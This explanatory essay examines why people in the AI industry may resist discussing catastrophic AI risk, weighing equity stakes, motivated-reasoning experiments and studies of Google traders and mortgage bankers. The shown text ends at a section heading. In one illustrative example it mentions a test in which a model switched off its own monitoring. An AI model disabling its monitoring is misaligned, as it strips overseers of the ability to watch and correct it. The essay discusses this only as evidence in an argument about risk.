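# Why discussion of AI risk is sometimes resisted in the technology industry: financial stakes, motivated reasoning and the cost of dissent

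## What the argument claims and what else could explain the resistance

AI risk is the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm. The term can cover anything from discriminatory software to autonomous weapons, but the people who argue about it mostly mean catastrophe, up to human extinction. Some people in the technology industry dismiss that possibility or would rather not discuss it. One popular explanation is that people whose income depends on AI will find reasons not to take its dangers seriously.

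In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell collected examples of several forms of resistance from his own field. Well-known researchers had argued that superhuman AI is no cause for worry because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. Andrew Ng, a leading expert on machine learning, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, responded that arguing against AI means arguing against safer cars. Russell also interpreted some public statements as advice to keep quiet to avoid scaring off funders.

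The financial explanation is a claim about how far to trust speakers who have money at stake. They may still be right, since a person can hold a true belief for a bad reason.

### From Sinclair's remark to stock options

Writers who make the argument like to quote Upton Sinclair, the American novelist who lost the 1934 race for governor of California. "It is difficult to get a man to understand something," he used to tell his audiences, "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it!" O'Toole (2017) found the line in the San Francisco Chronicle of 11 December 1934 and reported it in *Quote*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. According to WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations, the line also appears in chapter 20 of Sinclair's 1935 book about the campaign, and people often misattribute the thought to H. L. Mencken.

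O'Toole also found an earlier version of the idea in a 1922 book by C. E. M. Joad, in which a character complains that no parson will admit an agnostic's arguments, because his salary depends on not losing to them. Unlike Sinclair's man, who fails to understand, Joad's parson may understand perfectly well and still not admit the arguments. This small difference matters a good deal later.

Seth Baum's 2018 journal article from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, applied a version of the idea to superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Baum compared AI companies to the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about the link between smoking and cancer to hold off regulation. He thought AI companies might one day do the same, and that they would be good at it because, unlike in tobacco, the experts best placed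 to judge the danger are the people building the technology. But he found very little of this happening. Sceptics were not running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects that aimed at artificial general intelligence (AI able to reason across many fields), only two were dismissive of the risk. There were clearer hints that academics were protecting the reputation and funding of their field, which had suffered before when grand predictions failed. Baum took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

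Russell's account is more psychological. He wrote that a perceived threat to a "lifelong vocation" can lead intelligent people to say things they would later wish to retract. When a panel of AI researchers declared superhuman robots probably impossible, he suspected that they found the prospect uncomfortable and were closing ranks against what they took for an attack on AI. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the same chapter, names this tribalism as the main reason. Russell's discussion of motives covers vocation, tribe and research funding but not salaries or shares, so he is a weak source for the claim that pay distorts judgment.

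In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued that people whose career, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He quoted Sinclair and pointed to tobacco and oil companies. He called the conflict of interest unquestionable. That is a fair description of the incentives, but it does not show that they changed anyone's mind, and he did not measure whether they had. He also assumed part of the answer by defining "AI risk denial" as doubt that contradicts a scientific consensus. He conceded that the evidence is weaker for future superintelligent systems and that "skepticism" is the more reasonable word there, but most of the dispute is about those systems.

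Sinclair's line has stayed in use. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone, quoted it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* recounts, they set the hope of riches beside the hope of glory and the pleasure of hard puzzles. Yet the two also describe a fact that fits the simple argument badly. If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the book's online supplement, notes that several heads of AI companies openly acknowledge the danger. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." An enormous financial interest evidently does not stop everyone from saying such things. (Critics have an answer to this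 too, namely that warnings can also serve a company's interests.)

### What an employee has at stake

A financial stake is anything a person stands to gain or lose depending on how a company does, and salary may be the smallest part of it. AI companies also pay employees in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. An option, for example, is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance, so its value is the difference between that price and the market price. Equity usually vests, meaning that employees come to own it in instalments over several years, and those who leave early lose the rest. A person may also own shares in other AI firms, directly or through a fund.

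These ties create different incentives. A good engineer who resigns can probably replace the salary within weeks but forfeits any unvested equity. Employees keep their vested shares when they leave, so a former employee may have as large a financial stake in the company as a current one. Shares in several AI firms give their owner an interest in the whole industry rather than in one employer.

The financial stakes are now very large. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in a private funding round in May. Hugh Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) cites the company's registration filing, which showed that employees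 held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion other equity awards. At $83 a share, those options were worth an average of about $80 each.

Preston Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the total at $232 billion for 5,300 employees, or roughly $44 million each. The average is misleading because early hires hold so much. Cameron reported an estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million and 600 have more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee has something like $10 million.

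Four days after the listing, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) put staff gains much higher, at $430 billion. The share counts in the filing give only about $277 billion, even at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The seven founders, with around $20 billion each, may account for most of the difference, but $232 billion is the safer figure for employees at the offer price.

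Very little of this was cash on the first day. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock that day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. The remaining stock, more than half, stays tied to the share price for longer. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

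OpenAI has not listed yet, though Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expects it to do so in 2027. Until it lists, its employees can sell their shares only privately. At a company such as Google, the value of employees' shares depends less on AI because the share price also reflects a large advertising business. Outside investors can do as well as staff. A venture capital firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher put $435 million into Anthropic, and Cameron reported that the stake is now worth around $7 billion.

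These totals don't measure pressure, because someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to resign, and in that respect is freer than a colleague who has a mortgage and is due a first tranche of equity in March. The relevant figure is how much a person still stands to lose if AI development slows or the share price falls, and the newspapers do not report that.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

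Suppose a journalist asks an engineer at a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models) whether AI could lead to catastrophe, and the engineer says there is no reason to worry. At least four things could explain that answer.

The engineer may sincerely believe it, and money may have helped form that belief. In motivated reasoning, people weigh evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion they want, usually without noticing. Psychologists can produce this effect in the laboratory. An engineer who reasons this way is not lying, and would say the same thing to a spouse or an anonymous pollster. Upton Sinclair described this when he wrote that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

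The engineer may also recognize the risk and deny it deliberately. The standard precedents for deliberate denial are the tobacco and oil companies, which Yampolskiy cites. Baum cited ExxonMobil, whose own scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company's publicity cast doubt on it. That case also shows that executives and press officers can manage such denial by themselves while everyone else at the company speaks honestly. A junior engineer has little to gain by lying to a journalist.

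Fear could also explain the resistance. The engineer may be worried about AI risk but think that saying so would mean losing a job, some equity or a few friends. Russell observed that a member of the "pro-technology tribe" who is too honest about a problem looks like a traitor to the others. Fear explains a shrug or a "no comment" better than it explains a confident dismissal, since a frightened person can usually decline to answer.

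The remaining possibility is that the engineer disagrees on the merits. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, has argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. Yann LeCun, then directing AI research at Facebook, argued that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless somebody builds one in. Russell thinks both arguments fail, but neither has anything to do with pay, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who does not work in the industry, has made a case close to LeCun's. Baum also noted that most of the sceptics he reviewed did not appear to have industry ties, which counts against the view that money explains most of the resistance.

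Some people who disagree on the merits have never heard the arguments, or have heard only poor versions of them. Yampolskiy gave both as causes of scepticism, and added that skill in building AI is not the same as expertise in its safety. He listed conflicts of interest last.

The explanations differ in what one should expect to observe.

| Explanation | Public and anonymous answers | What should change the person's statements | Evidence that would count for it |
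|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief bent by interest | Match | A change in the person's stake | People with a lot to lose are more sceptical than similar colleagues with little |
| Deliberate denial | May differ, though a liar can lie anonymously too | A change in what the lie earns or costs | Private messages and internal documents at odds with public statements |
| Silence from fear | Differ: people admit more worry anonymously | Protection from punishment, or a safe exit | Former employees disclose worries they held back |
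| Disagreement on the merits | Match | New evidence, or a first meeting with the better arguments | People with the same knowledge and no stake hold the same view |

Anonymous surveys are therefore a good test of whether fear keeps people quiet. They are a poor test of Sinclair's claim, because people whose financial interests have distorted their beliefs give the same answers as people who honestly disagree. Distinguishing the two requires looking at people's financial stakes, but people who think AI is safe are also more willing to join an AI company and accept its shares. Scepticism about AI risk would therefore be correlated with equity even if owning equity never changed anyone's mind.

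A better test would follow the same people as their financial stakes changed for reasons outside their control. Anthropic's valuation, for example, rose by more than half between May and November 2026. If financial stakes influence beliefs, employees with large holdings should have become less worried about AI risk over those months relative to colleagues in similar jobs with small holdings. The comparison is necessary because the technology also advanced during that period, which could have made anyone more or less worried.

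Company documents are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic (2026) filed for its listing on 26 October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". If he is right, readers cannot tell why from the filing alone. The company may have deliberately understated what its leaders believe, lawyers may have drafted the text in the flat style of such filings, or the leaders may think the danger is smaller than Mowshowitz does.

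Several of these explanations can hold at once in one company or one person. The forum essay *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x-risks from AGI* illustrates this with invented characters, though it grants that there are also rational arguments against the risk. Alan, a manager at a large technology company, avoids thinking about catastrophe because he wants the money for a house and his daughter's education. He also knows that the press office would make trouble if he voiced any worry. His financial interest and his fear both push him towards the same reassuring answer, and an anonymous survey would remove only the fear.

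Another character, Ada, is a young researcher who drops the slides on existential risk from her talk because two senior speakers before her sounded so confident. To feel better afterwards, she tries to persuade herself that they know the field better than she does and that her worries are probably wrong. If she succeeds, a survey a year later would show no gap between her public and private views, even though her change of mind began with fear rather than a better argument.

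## How a financial stake can change a sincere belief

People cannot believe something just because it would pay. If someone offered an engineer a million dollars to believe that a crashing program works, the engineer would have to lie to collect. So if money changes sincere beliefs, it must do so by changing how people look for evidence and judge it.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the classic account of how this could happen in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. Participants who only wanted to get the answer right generally thought more carefully and made fewer of the usual errors. Those who wanted a particular answer could think just as hard, but they drew on the memories and rules of reasoning most likely to produce it.

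### From a wish to a conclusion

An engineer with a lot of company stock might read a colleague's memo arguing that the next AI model could be dangerous. The engineer would like the memo to be wrong, and so starts by looking for reasons it might be, largely by searching memory. Kunda gave the example of people who want to believe they will do well academically. They may recall more of their successes than their failures and come up with theories about why their personality suits them to study. The engineer might similarly remember earlier warnings that came to nothing, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different examples to mind.

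The engineer also judges the memo's evidence more harshly than reassuring evidence. In one of Kunda's experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Consumption made no such difference among men, who presumably knew as much about caffeine, and it mattered among women only when the article described serious health risks. In a later experiment, people who had reason to dislike a study's result listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated the methods lower.

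At some point the checking has to stop. Kunda discussed a theory from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues, who thought that people follow much the same line of reasoning whatever they hope to conclude, but halt it at different moments. An engineer who finds a decent objection on page two of the memo can stop there. If the memo had been reassuring, the engineer might never have started looking for objections. (Kunda thought that wishes also change which facts and rules people consider in the first place.)

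The engineer then tends to remember what supports the conclusion already reached. In Thompson and Loewenstein's (1992) *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, people negotiated under the threat of a costly strike and remembered more of the facts that helped their own side. A month later, the engineer may likewise remember the objection better than the memo.

Kunda argued that motivated reasoning is limited because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, and reach the conclusion they want only if they can find enough support for it. The caffeine drinkers still recognised strong methods as strong, though less so than other readers did. In a 1979 experiment Kunda described, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read research on whether it deters crime. Both groups criticised the methods of the study that contradicted their view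 more harshly. But when they had read only one study, and had not yet seen a list of criticisms, both groups moved towards its conclusion.

This limit matters more for some questions than others. An engineer can hardly explain away a program that crashes every time it starts. But the claim that future AI systems could cause a catastrophe depends on forecasts and analogies, and competent people have published objections to most of them. Anyone can therefore find a respectable reason to reject the claim or to accept it, whichever they prefer.

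### Giving people a side at random

Kunda acknowledged that much of the older evidence could not separate people's motives from their prior beliefs. Researchers found in 1965, for example, that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on smoking. The smokers may have wanted the report to be wrong, or they may have smoked because they already thought smoking was fairly safe. The same ambiguity applies to engineers who accept shares in an AI company. Experimenters can avoid it by assigning people to sides at random, so that both sides start with the same opinions on average.

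*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, describes an experiment in which participants read 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit. A motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The participants guessed how much a judge who had read the same material awarded, with a $1 bonus for a guess within $5,000. Then they negotiated a settlement in pairs, one as the motorcyclist and the other as the driver.

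The experiment varied when participants learned which side they were on, as David Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) describe. Some learned their side before reading the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guess. Everyone had the same facts and the same money at stake in the negotiation, yet pairs who had known their sides while reading settled less often. According to Autor's notes, the hypothesis behind the design was that people find it easier to read information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, likewise concluded that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively.

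Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then gave the lawsuit to 98 business students, who played for points towards their course grade. On average, students playing the motorcyclist expected the judge to award $21,783 more than their opponents did. That gap was more than two-thirds of the judge's actual award of $30,560. When other students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap fell to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

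In earlier work, telling people about the bias made no difference. They expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune. If AI employees are similar, reminding them of their conflict of interest will do little good. Asking them to write down the best case against their own view might do more.

The original experiment probably overstated the effect, though. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated it in a computer laboratory. Again, people who knew their side before reading settled less often, but the difference was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still called the replication successful, which seems to overstate their results.

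Being assigned a side can produce this kind of bias even when no money is at stake. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) describes a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. Most had 40 minutes or less with the case. Afterwards, more than half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those who had argued for the other side. Students who had played judges fell in between. Reminding students to answer as "a neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect.

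The students gained nothing if their prediction came true, so "wishful thinking" seems an odd name for their bias. Engel and Glöckner (2013), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, tested another explanation, that people make sense of a messy case by fitting it into a coherent story. They then give more weight to facts that suit the story and less to the others. Spamann thought this explanation fitted the evidence better, because the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a reason to favour a side. An engineer who spends all week explaining to customers why a product is safe might therefore come to believe it, even if they own no shares in the company.

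### Separating the money from the role

In ordinary jobs, the pay and the role come together. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tried to separate them in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010). They first gave five difficult accounting problems to 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but these were professionals, and many were wary because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

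In another of their experiments, groups of four people negotiated the sale of a fictional company, with a buyer, a seller and an agent advising each. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and the rest depended on their client to reward them afterwards. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenters would see, and could earn an extra $3 for coming within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million.

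Even in private, the agents' valuations favored their clients. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the experts'.

The type of pay did not significantly affect the agents' private valuations. Agents paid a flat fee favoured their clients even though they had nothing to gain from it. This complicates the claim that money distorts beliefs about AI risk. If loyalty to a team is enough to bias people, an employee with no shares could be as biased as a colleague with shares worth millions, and so could a volunteer for a campaign against AI.

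But the experiment is weak evidence that money doesn't matter. It had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, and they stood to gain only a few dollars. Moore and colleagues also suggested why money might not change beliefs. People who argue for one side because they are paid to can tell themselves they are doing it for the money. Those who do it for a colleague or a cause don't have that explanation, and may change their beliefs to match what they have said. By that logic, an engineer who admits to working for the money could stay quite worried about AI.

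### When the commission comes first

Better evidence that money can matter comes from *Bribing the Self* (2020), in which Uri Gneezy and colleagues had people recommend one of two investments to a client. More than 2,000 people took part online, according to RIA Intel's *Advisor Ethics Can Resemble a House of Mirrors*. One group learned before looking at the investments that they would earn a commission for recommending a particular one. A second group learned this only after evaluating the investments privately, and a comparison group had no such commission.

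Advisers who knew about the commission from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid it. They also judged the two investments differently, so they were not simply giving advice that they privately thought was bad. According to a summary from Carnegie Mellon University, the commission did not influence advisers who had formed an opinion before hearing of it. They had the same reason to cheat the client, but they would have had to do it knowingly.

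Gneezy and colleagues also varied how easily the advisers could justify themselves. The bias persisted when advisers had even a thin excuse, but disappeared when they had none. This is close to what one would expect from Kunda's limit. It also fits some older studies she reviewed, in which people who were told they would have to defend their judgments reasoned more carefully only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

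If the pattern carries over to AI companies, employees who first considered AI risk after receiving shares should be more prone to bias, like the advisers who heard about the commission early. Someone who studied the arguments at university and formed a view before accepting an offer is more like the advisers who heard about it late. Surveys could check this by asking people when they first read about the subject.

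Jobs that involve persuading others may add to the effect. In a 2020 post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele described an experiment in which people took an intellectual test and then bet on how well they had done. People who knew they could earn money by convincing others of their ability became more confident in it, even though overconfidence could cost them money on the bets. Greater confidence also made them more persuasive. A founder who pitches to investors every week has a similar incentive.

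*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. It found that, before the debate started, experienced debaters had already shifted their factual beliefs towards the side they had to argue and become more confident in it. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments, but they persisted after debaters heard an hour of the other side's arguments, and also when the researchers paid ten times as much for accurate answers.

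A payment can also continue to affect people's judgment after it ends. Zhuoqiong Chen, an economist who studied advice on risky decisions, reported that advisers who had once given biased advice for a bonus kept giving it, with a clear conscience. Former employees who have sold all their shares may therefore be less neutral than they look.

### What a comfortable belief costs

Economists have asked when a false belief benefits the person who holds it. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker assumed that people enjoy looking forward to good things and suffer from expecting bad ones. Optimism therefore makes them happier now, but acting on it leads to worse decisions. In their model, people hold the beliefs that best balance these two effects.

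A simplified model shows why a person nearly always gains from some optimism. Let *x* be how far the person's estimate of a danger falls below what the evidence supports. The comfort grows roughly in proportion to this error, so it can be written as *ax*. The harm from bad decisions grows more like the square of the error, *cx*², because a slightly wrong belief usually leads to a slightly wrong decision, which does very little harm. The net benefit, *ax* − *cx*², is highest at *x* = *a*/(2*c*). This best value of *x* is above zero whenever the belief brings any comfort, and it is large when errors do little harm.

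For an engineer at a large AI company, they may be very cheap. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe but the engineer could settle on 1%. The lower figure lets the engineer enjoy the work, and look forward to spending the proceeds of the shares, which together are worth $20,000 a year in peace of mind. At 10%, the engineer would argue for delaying the next model. Suppose too that this argument has one chance in 100,000 of changing the company's decision, and that a delay would reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the engineer values his or her own life at $10 million, the expected personal cost of the error is:

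$10 million × 0.01 × 1/100,000 = $1

So the engineer pays a dollar for comfort worth $20,000. The same error would cost $50,000 for a chief executive with a 50% chance of changing the decision. That should make the executive more careful, unless the comfort is also worth much more to someone with billions of dollars in shares.

The calculation assumes that the engineer is selfish. For an engineer who cared equally about all eight billion people alive, the $1 would become $8 billion, far more than the comfortable belief is worth. Few people care on that scale, but many AI researchers say they chose the field to benefit humanity, and they have more reason than the selfish engineer to get the answer right.

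The model also implies that the same engineer should be more realistic about the company's share price than about human extinction, since a mistake about when to sell comes straight out of his or her own pocket. (Studies of real shareholders, discussed in the next section, bear on this.)

The model is not a literal account of how people form beliefs. Nobody arrives at 10% from the evidence and then picks 1% for comfort, because remembering the choice would take away the comfort. Kunda's steps suggest how people might end up at the lower figure without noticing. The experiments also give less support than one might hope to the idea that people weigh comfort against the consequences of being wrong. If they did, much higher pay for accuracy should have made the debaters less biased, and it did not. Perhaps the pay was still too small to matter, or perhaps the debaters were already biased by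 the time they thought about it.

### Why disagreement does not prove bias

Two careful people can read the same evidence and still disagree because they started with different opinions. The usual way to show this is with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying a person's starting odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by this ratio gives their updated odds.

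Suppose Hanna thinks there is a 2% chance that AI companies will lose control of a future model, and Tomas thinks there is a 40% chance. They read about a test in which a model switched off its own monitoring, and they agree that this result is four times as likely if the companies will lose control as if they won't. Hanna's odds go from 2:98 to 8:98, a probability of about 7.5%. Tomas's go from 40:60 to 160:60, or about 73%. Neither has made a mistake, but the gap between them has grown from 38 percentage points to 65.

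Oskar also starts at 40%, but he owns a lot of stock. He finds some fault with the test and treats the result as only 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

| Reader | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio used | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna | 2% | 4 | 7.5% |
| Tomas | 40% | 4 | 73% |
| Oskar | 40% | 1.5 | 50% |

If four is the right figure, Oskar is the only biased reader of the three. But a journalist looking for someone in denial would pick Hanna, because Oskar is far more worried than she is and became more worried after reading the report.

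Even the likelihood ratio can differ for honest reasons. Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, gives the example of someone who trusts American elections and is therefore more suspicious of a report of fraud than someone who does not. Oskar might have good grounds for doubting that test. Yang argues that researchers have to look at how people reach their conclusions, including whether they search harder when a result is unwelcome and whether they change their minds about the right method once they see which answer it gives.

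Yang looked for these signs in four AI agents. He gave them the same artificial medical data under different labels and asked whether the exposure named in the label caused throat cancer. They answered yes more often when the label was alcohol than when it was COVID-19 vaccination, in line with their existing beliefs. Some agents also analysed the data differently depending on the label, although this was less clear in similar tasks about elections and wars. The agents had no financial stake in the answer, so a strong prior opinion may be enough to produce the selective reasoning that critics attribute to money.

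To test whether a financial stake changes sincere belief, an experimenter should therefore assign the stakes at random. The experimenter should also pay participants for accuracy, so that anyone who answers out of loyalty loses money. Given the result of Moore and colleagues, the stake should also vary separately from the participant's role.

These methods are hard to apply to AI employees. Companies do not assign shares at random, though comparing two similar people who joined just before and just after a jump in the share price might come close to random assignment. Paying for accurate predictions is harder still, because nobody would be alive to collect the payment for correctly predicting human extinction. Researchers would have to use questions that can be answered sooner, such as whether the company's next model will fail a particular safety test.

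### When people treat good and bad news alike

Some experiments have found no bias towards good financial news. Earlier researchers had reported that people give good news more weight than bad when it concerns personal qualities such as their own intelligence. In *Belief Updating* (2021), the economist Kai Barron tested whether the same is true when only money is at stake. Participants stood to earn more if one possibility was true rather than another, and they received a series of imperfect clues about which was true. On average, they gave good and bad news about equal weight and updated their beliefs roughly as probability theory prescribes. Individuals varied considerably, but Barron found no sizeable group that favoured good news.

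Barron's result may reflect how little room the participants had to fool themselves. They knew how reliable each clue was, so they could not discount an unwelcome one by finding fault with its methods, as the caffeine drinkers did. The advisers in *Bribing the Self* also stopped favouring the commission once they had no excuse left. The simplest explanation, though, is that money alone does not change beliefs much, which would also fit the weak effect of pay on the agents in the sale experiment.

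The clues in Barron's experiment were not about the participants' abilities or characters either. An AI engineer who hears that the work may be dangerous has pride in a career and a reputation as a decent person to protect, as well as the value of some shares. Finally, the sums were small and the participants soon learned what they had earned, so a hopeful belief could give them only brief pleasure. Laboratories can't afford to test whether $10 million that vests over four years has a stronger effect.

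## What studies of shareholders and employees have found

No researcher appears to have given people AI shares at random and then measured their beliefs about AI risk. Experiments on opinions about AI have varied other things. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026), an experiment registered in June of that year, randomly varies which videos people watch and what they read about capital. Participants then answer questions about jobs, incomes and AI regulation.

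The nearest evidence comes from outside AI, and none of it combines large stakes with random assignment. Some studies look at employees who had a lot at stake, but those employees had chosen their jobs, so they may have differed from other people to begin with. In other studies, researchers gave people shares at random, but the shares were worth only $20 to $100.

### What employees bet and what they bought

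In April 2005, Google opened an internal market where employees could bet on questions such as how many people would use Gmail or whether a product would be ready on time. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) analyses the market's first two and a half years. Employees received play money every quarter to trade claims, each of which paid one unit if a particular answer turned out right. A price of 0.60 meant traders thought the answer about 60% likely. At the end of the quarter, the play money became raffle tickets for prizes worth $25 to $100 per active trader. Of the 6,425 employees with an account, 1,463 traded at least once.

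On average, traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about 10 percentage points. They did worst on questions with two possible answers, where the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but turned out to be right only about 20% of the time. Bad luck for Google probably doesn't explain the gap, because its share price more than tripled over the period.

New employees were more optimistic than colleagues who had been there longer. Traders also became more optimistic when the share price rose. When the shares' return was two percentage points higher on one day, their optimistic bias was 4.4 points larger the next day. These findings seem consistent with Upton Sinclair's remark that it is difficult to get a man to understand something when his salary depends on his not understanding it.

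The details fit his claim less well. A 2% rise barely changes what an employee stands to lose, and the extra optimism disappeared after a day, so it may just have been a good mood. If the size of the stake mattered, the bias should have grown as the share price tripled. Instead it shrank. Longer-serving employees had probably built up the most valuable equity, yet they bet more accurately than newcomers. Practice at trading may have made up for any bias their shares caused, but Cowgill and colleagues could not check this, because their records covered desks, projects and mailing lists rather than shareholdings. (Suitable records evidently exist. Zitzewitz lists a later working paper with Cowgill on equity pay that uses data on individual Google employees.)

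The bias was also limited to things that employees largely controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Traders were not too optimistic about demand for Google's products, which presumably affects the share price more than a new office does. Overconfidence about one's own work explains this better than share ownership does. That overconfidence could still affect judgments of AI risk, since whether a company can control its next model depends partly on its employees' work. They might be too hopeful about it even if they owned no shares.

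Some of the bets may not have been sincere. Google used them in its planning, according to The Dartmouth's *Google employees place bets, Zitzewitz analyzes data* (2008), so a team could have bid up its own project to look good, losing only a few raffle tickets.

Employees who sat close together tended to bet alike. A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to bet on an outcome if a colleague ten feet away was betting on it. The effect faded with distance, and people on different floors of a building bet no more alike than people in different cities. Friendship was a much weaker predictor of similar bets than distance, but people who turned to each other for professional advice did tend to bet alike.

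Google's American employees moved desks about every 90 days, which allowed Cowgill and colleagues to test whether neighbours bet alike because they sat together or because Google had seated like-minded people together. People's bets resembled those of their current neighbours and of those they had sat near three months earlier, but hardly resembled those of the people they would sit near three months later. So the agreement seems to have come from sitting together. This makes it harder to attribute a common opinion in a company to share ownership, because employees who own shares mostly sit among other employees who own shares.

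Despite the optimism, prices in Google's prediction markets predicted outcomes fairly well. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, extended the research to Ford and an unnamed third company, and found that prices at all three matched the true probabilities well (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*, 2015). At Ford, employees' bets on weekly car sales had a 25% lower mean squared error than the company's expert forecasts, although chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. People with a stake in a company can evidently forecast its affairs well when they soon find out whether they were right, which rarely happens with forecasts of catastrophe from AI.

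In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied bankers with large financial stakes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. Many people later suspected that the bankers had known what was coming. Cheng and colleagues looked at what the bankers had done with their own homes, because a banker who expected a crash would presumably have sold a second home, or at least not bought one.

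"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace the homes of 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities industry, most of them picked from the attendance list of its biggest conference in 2006. It compared them with 400 share analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property. In 2005, near the peak, the managers bought a second home or a more expensive replacement 12.1 times for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already had several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The managers were no quicker to sell before the crash, and over the decade their housing investments did significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

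This is good evidence against deliberate denial, at least about house prices in general, because people who secretly expect a crash do not usually buy a house beforehand. It is also relevant to the simple model in the previous section, in which people hold comfortable beliefs mainly when being wrong does them little harm. The managers made this mistake even though it was expensive. They paid an average of about $760,000 for a home, roughly twice their average recorded income.

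But the study cannot show that money caused the mistake, because the managers differed from the analysts and lawyers in more than having jobs that depended on mortgages. People who were optimistic about housing may have been more likely to go into mortgage finance. The managers also spent their days with others in the same business, and their average recorded income rose by 37% during the boom, which made second homes easier to afford. Cheng and colleagues had no data on how many of their employers' shares the managers owned or whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing stocks. They accepted that a rational person might have missed the bubble.

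The managers' sincerity about house prices does not mean they were honest about everything else. Lawsuits after the crisis turned up emails in which people in similar jobs called the mortgage securities garbage. A trader could have known that particular loans were bad and still believed that house prices would not fall nationwide. Likewise, an AI employee could know that a safety test was sloppy, keep quiet about it, and still sincerely believe that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

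### Giving people shares at random

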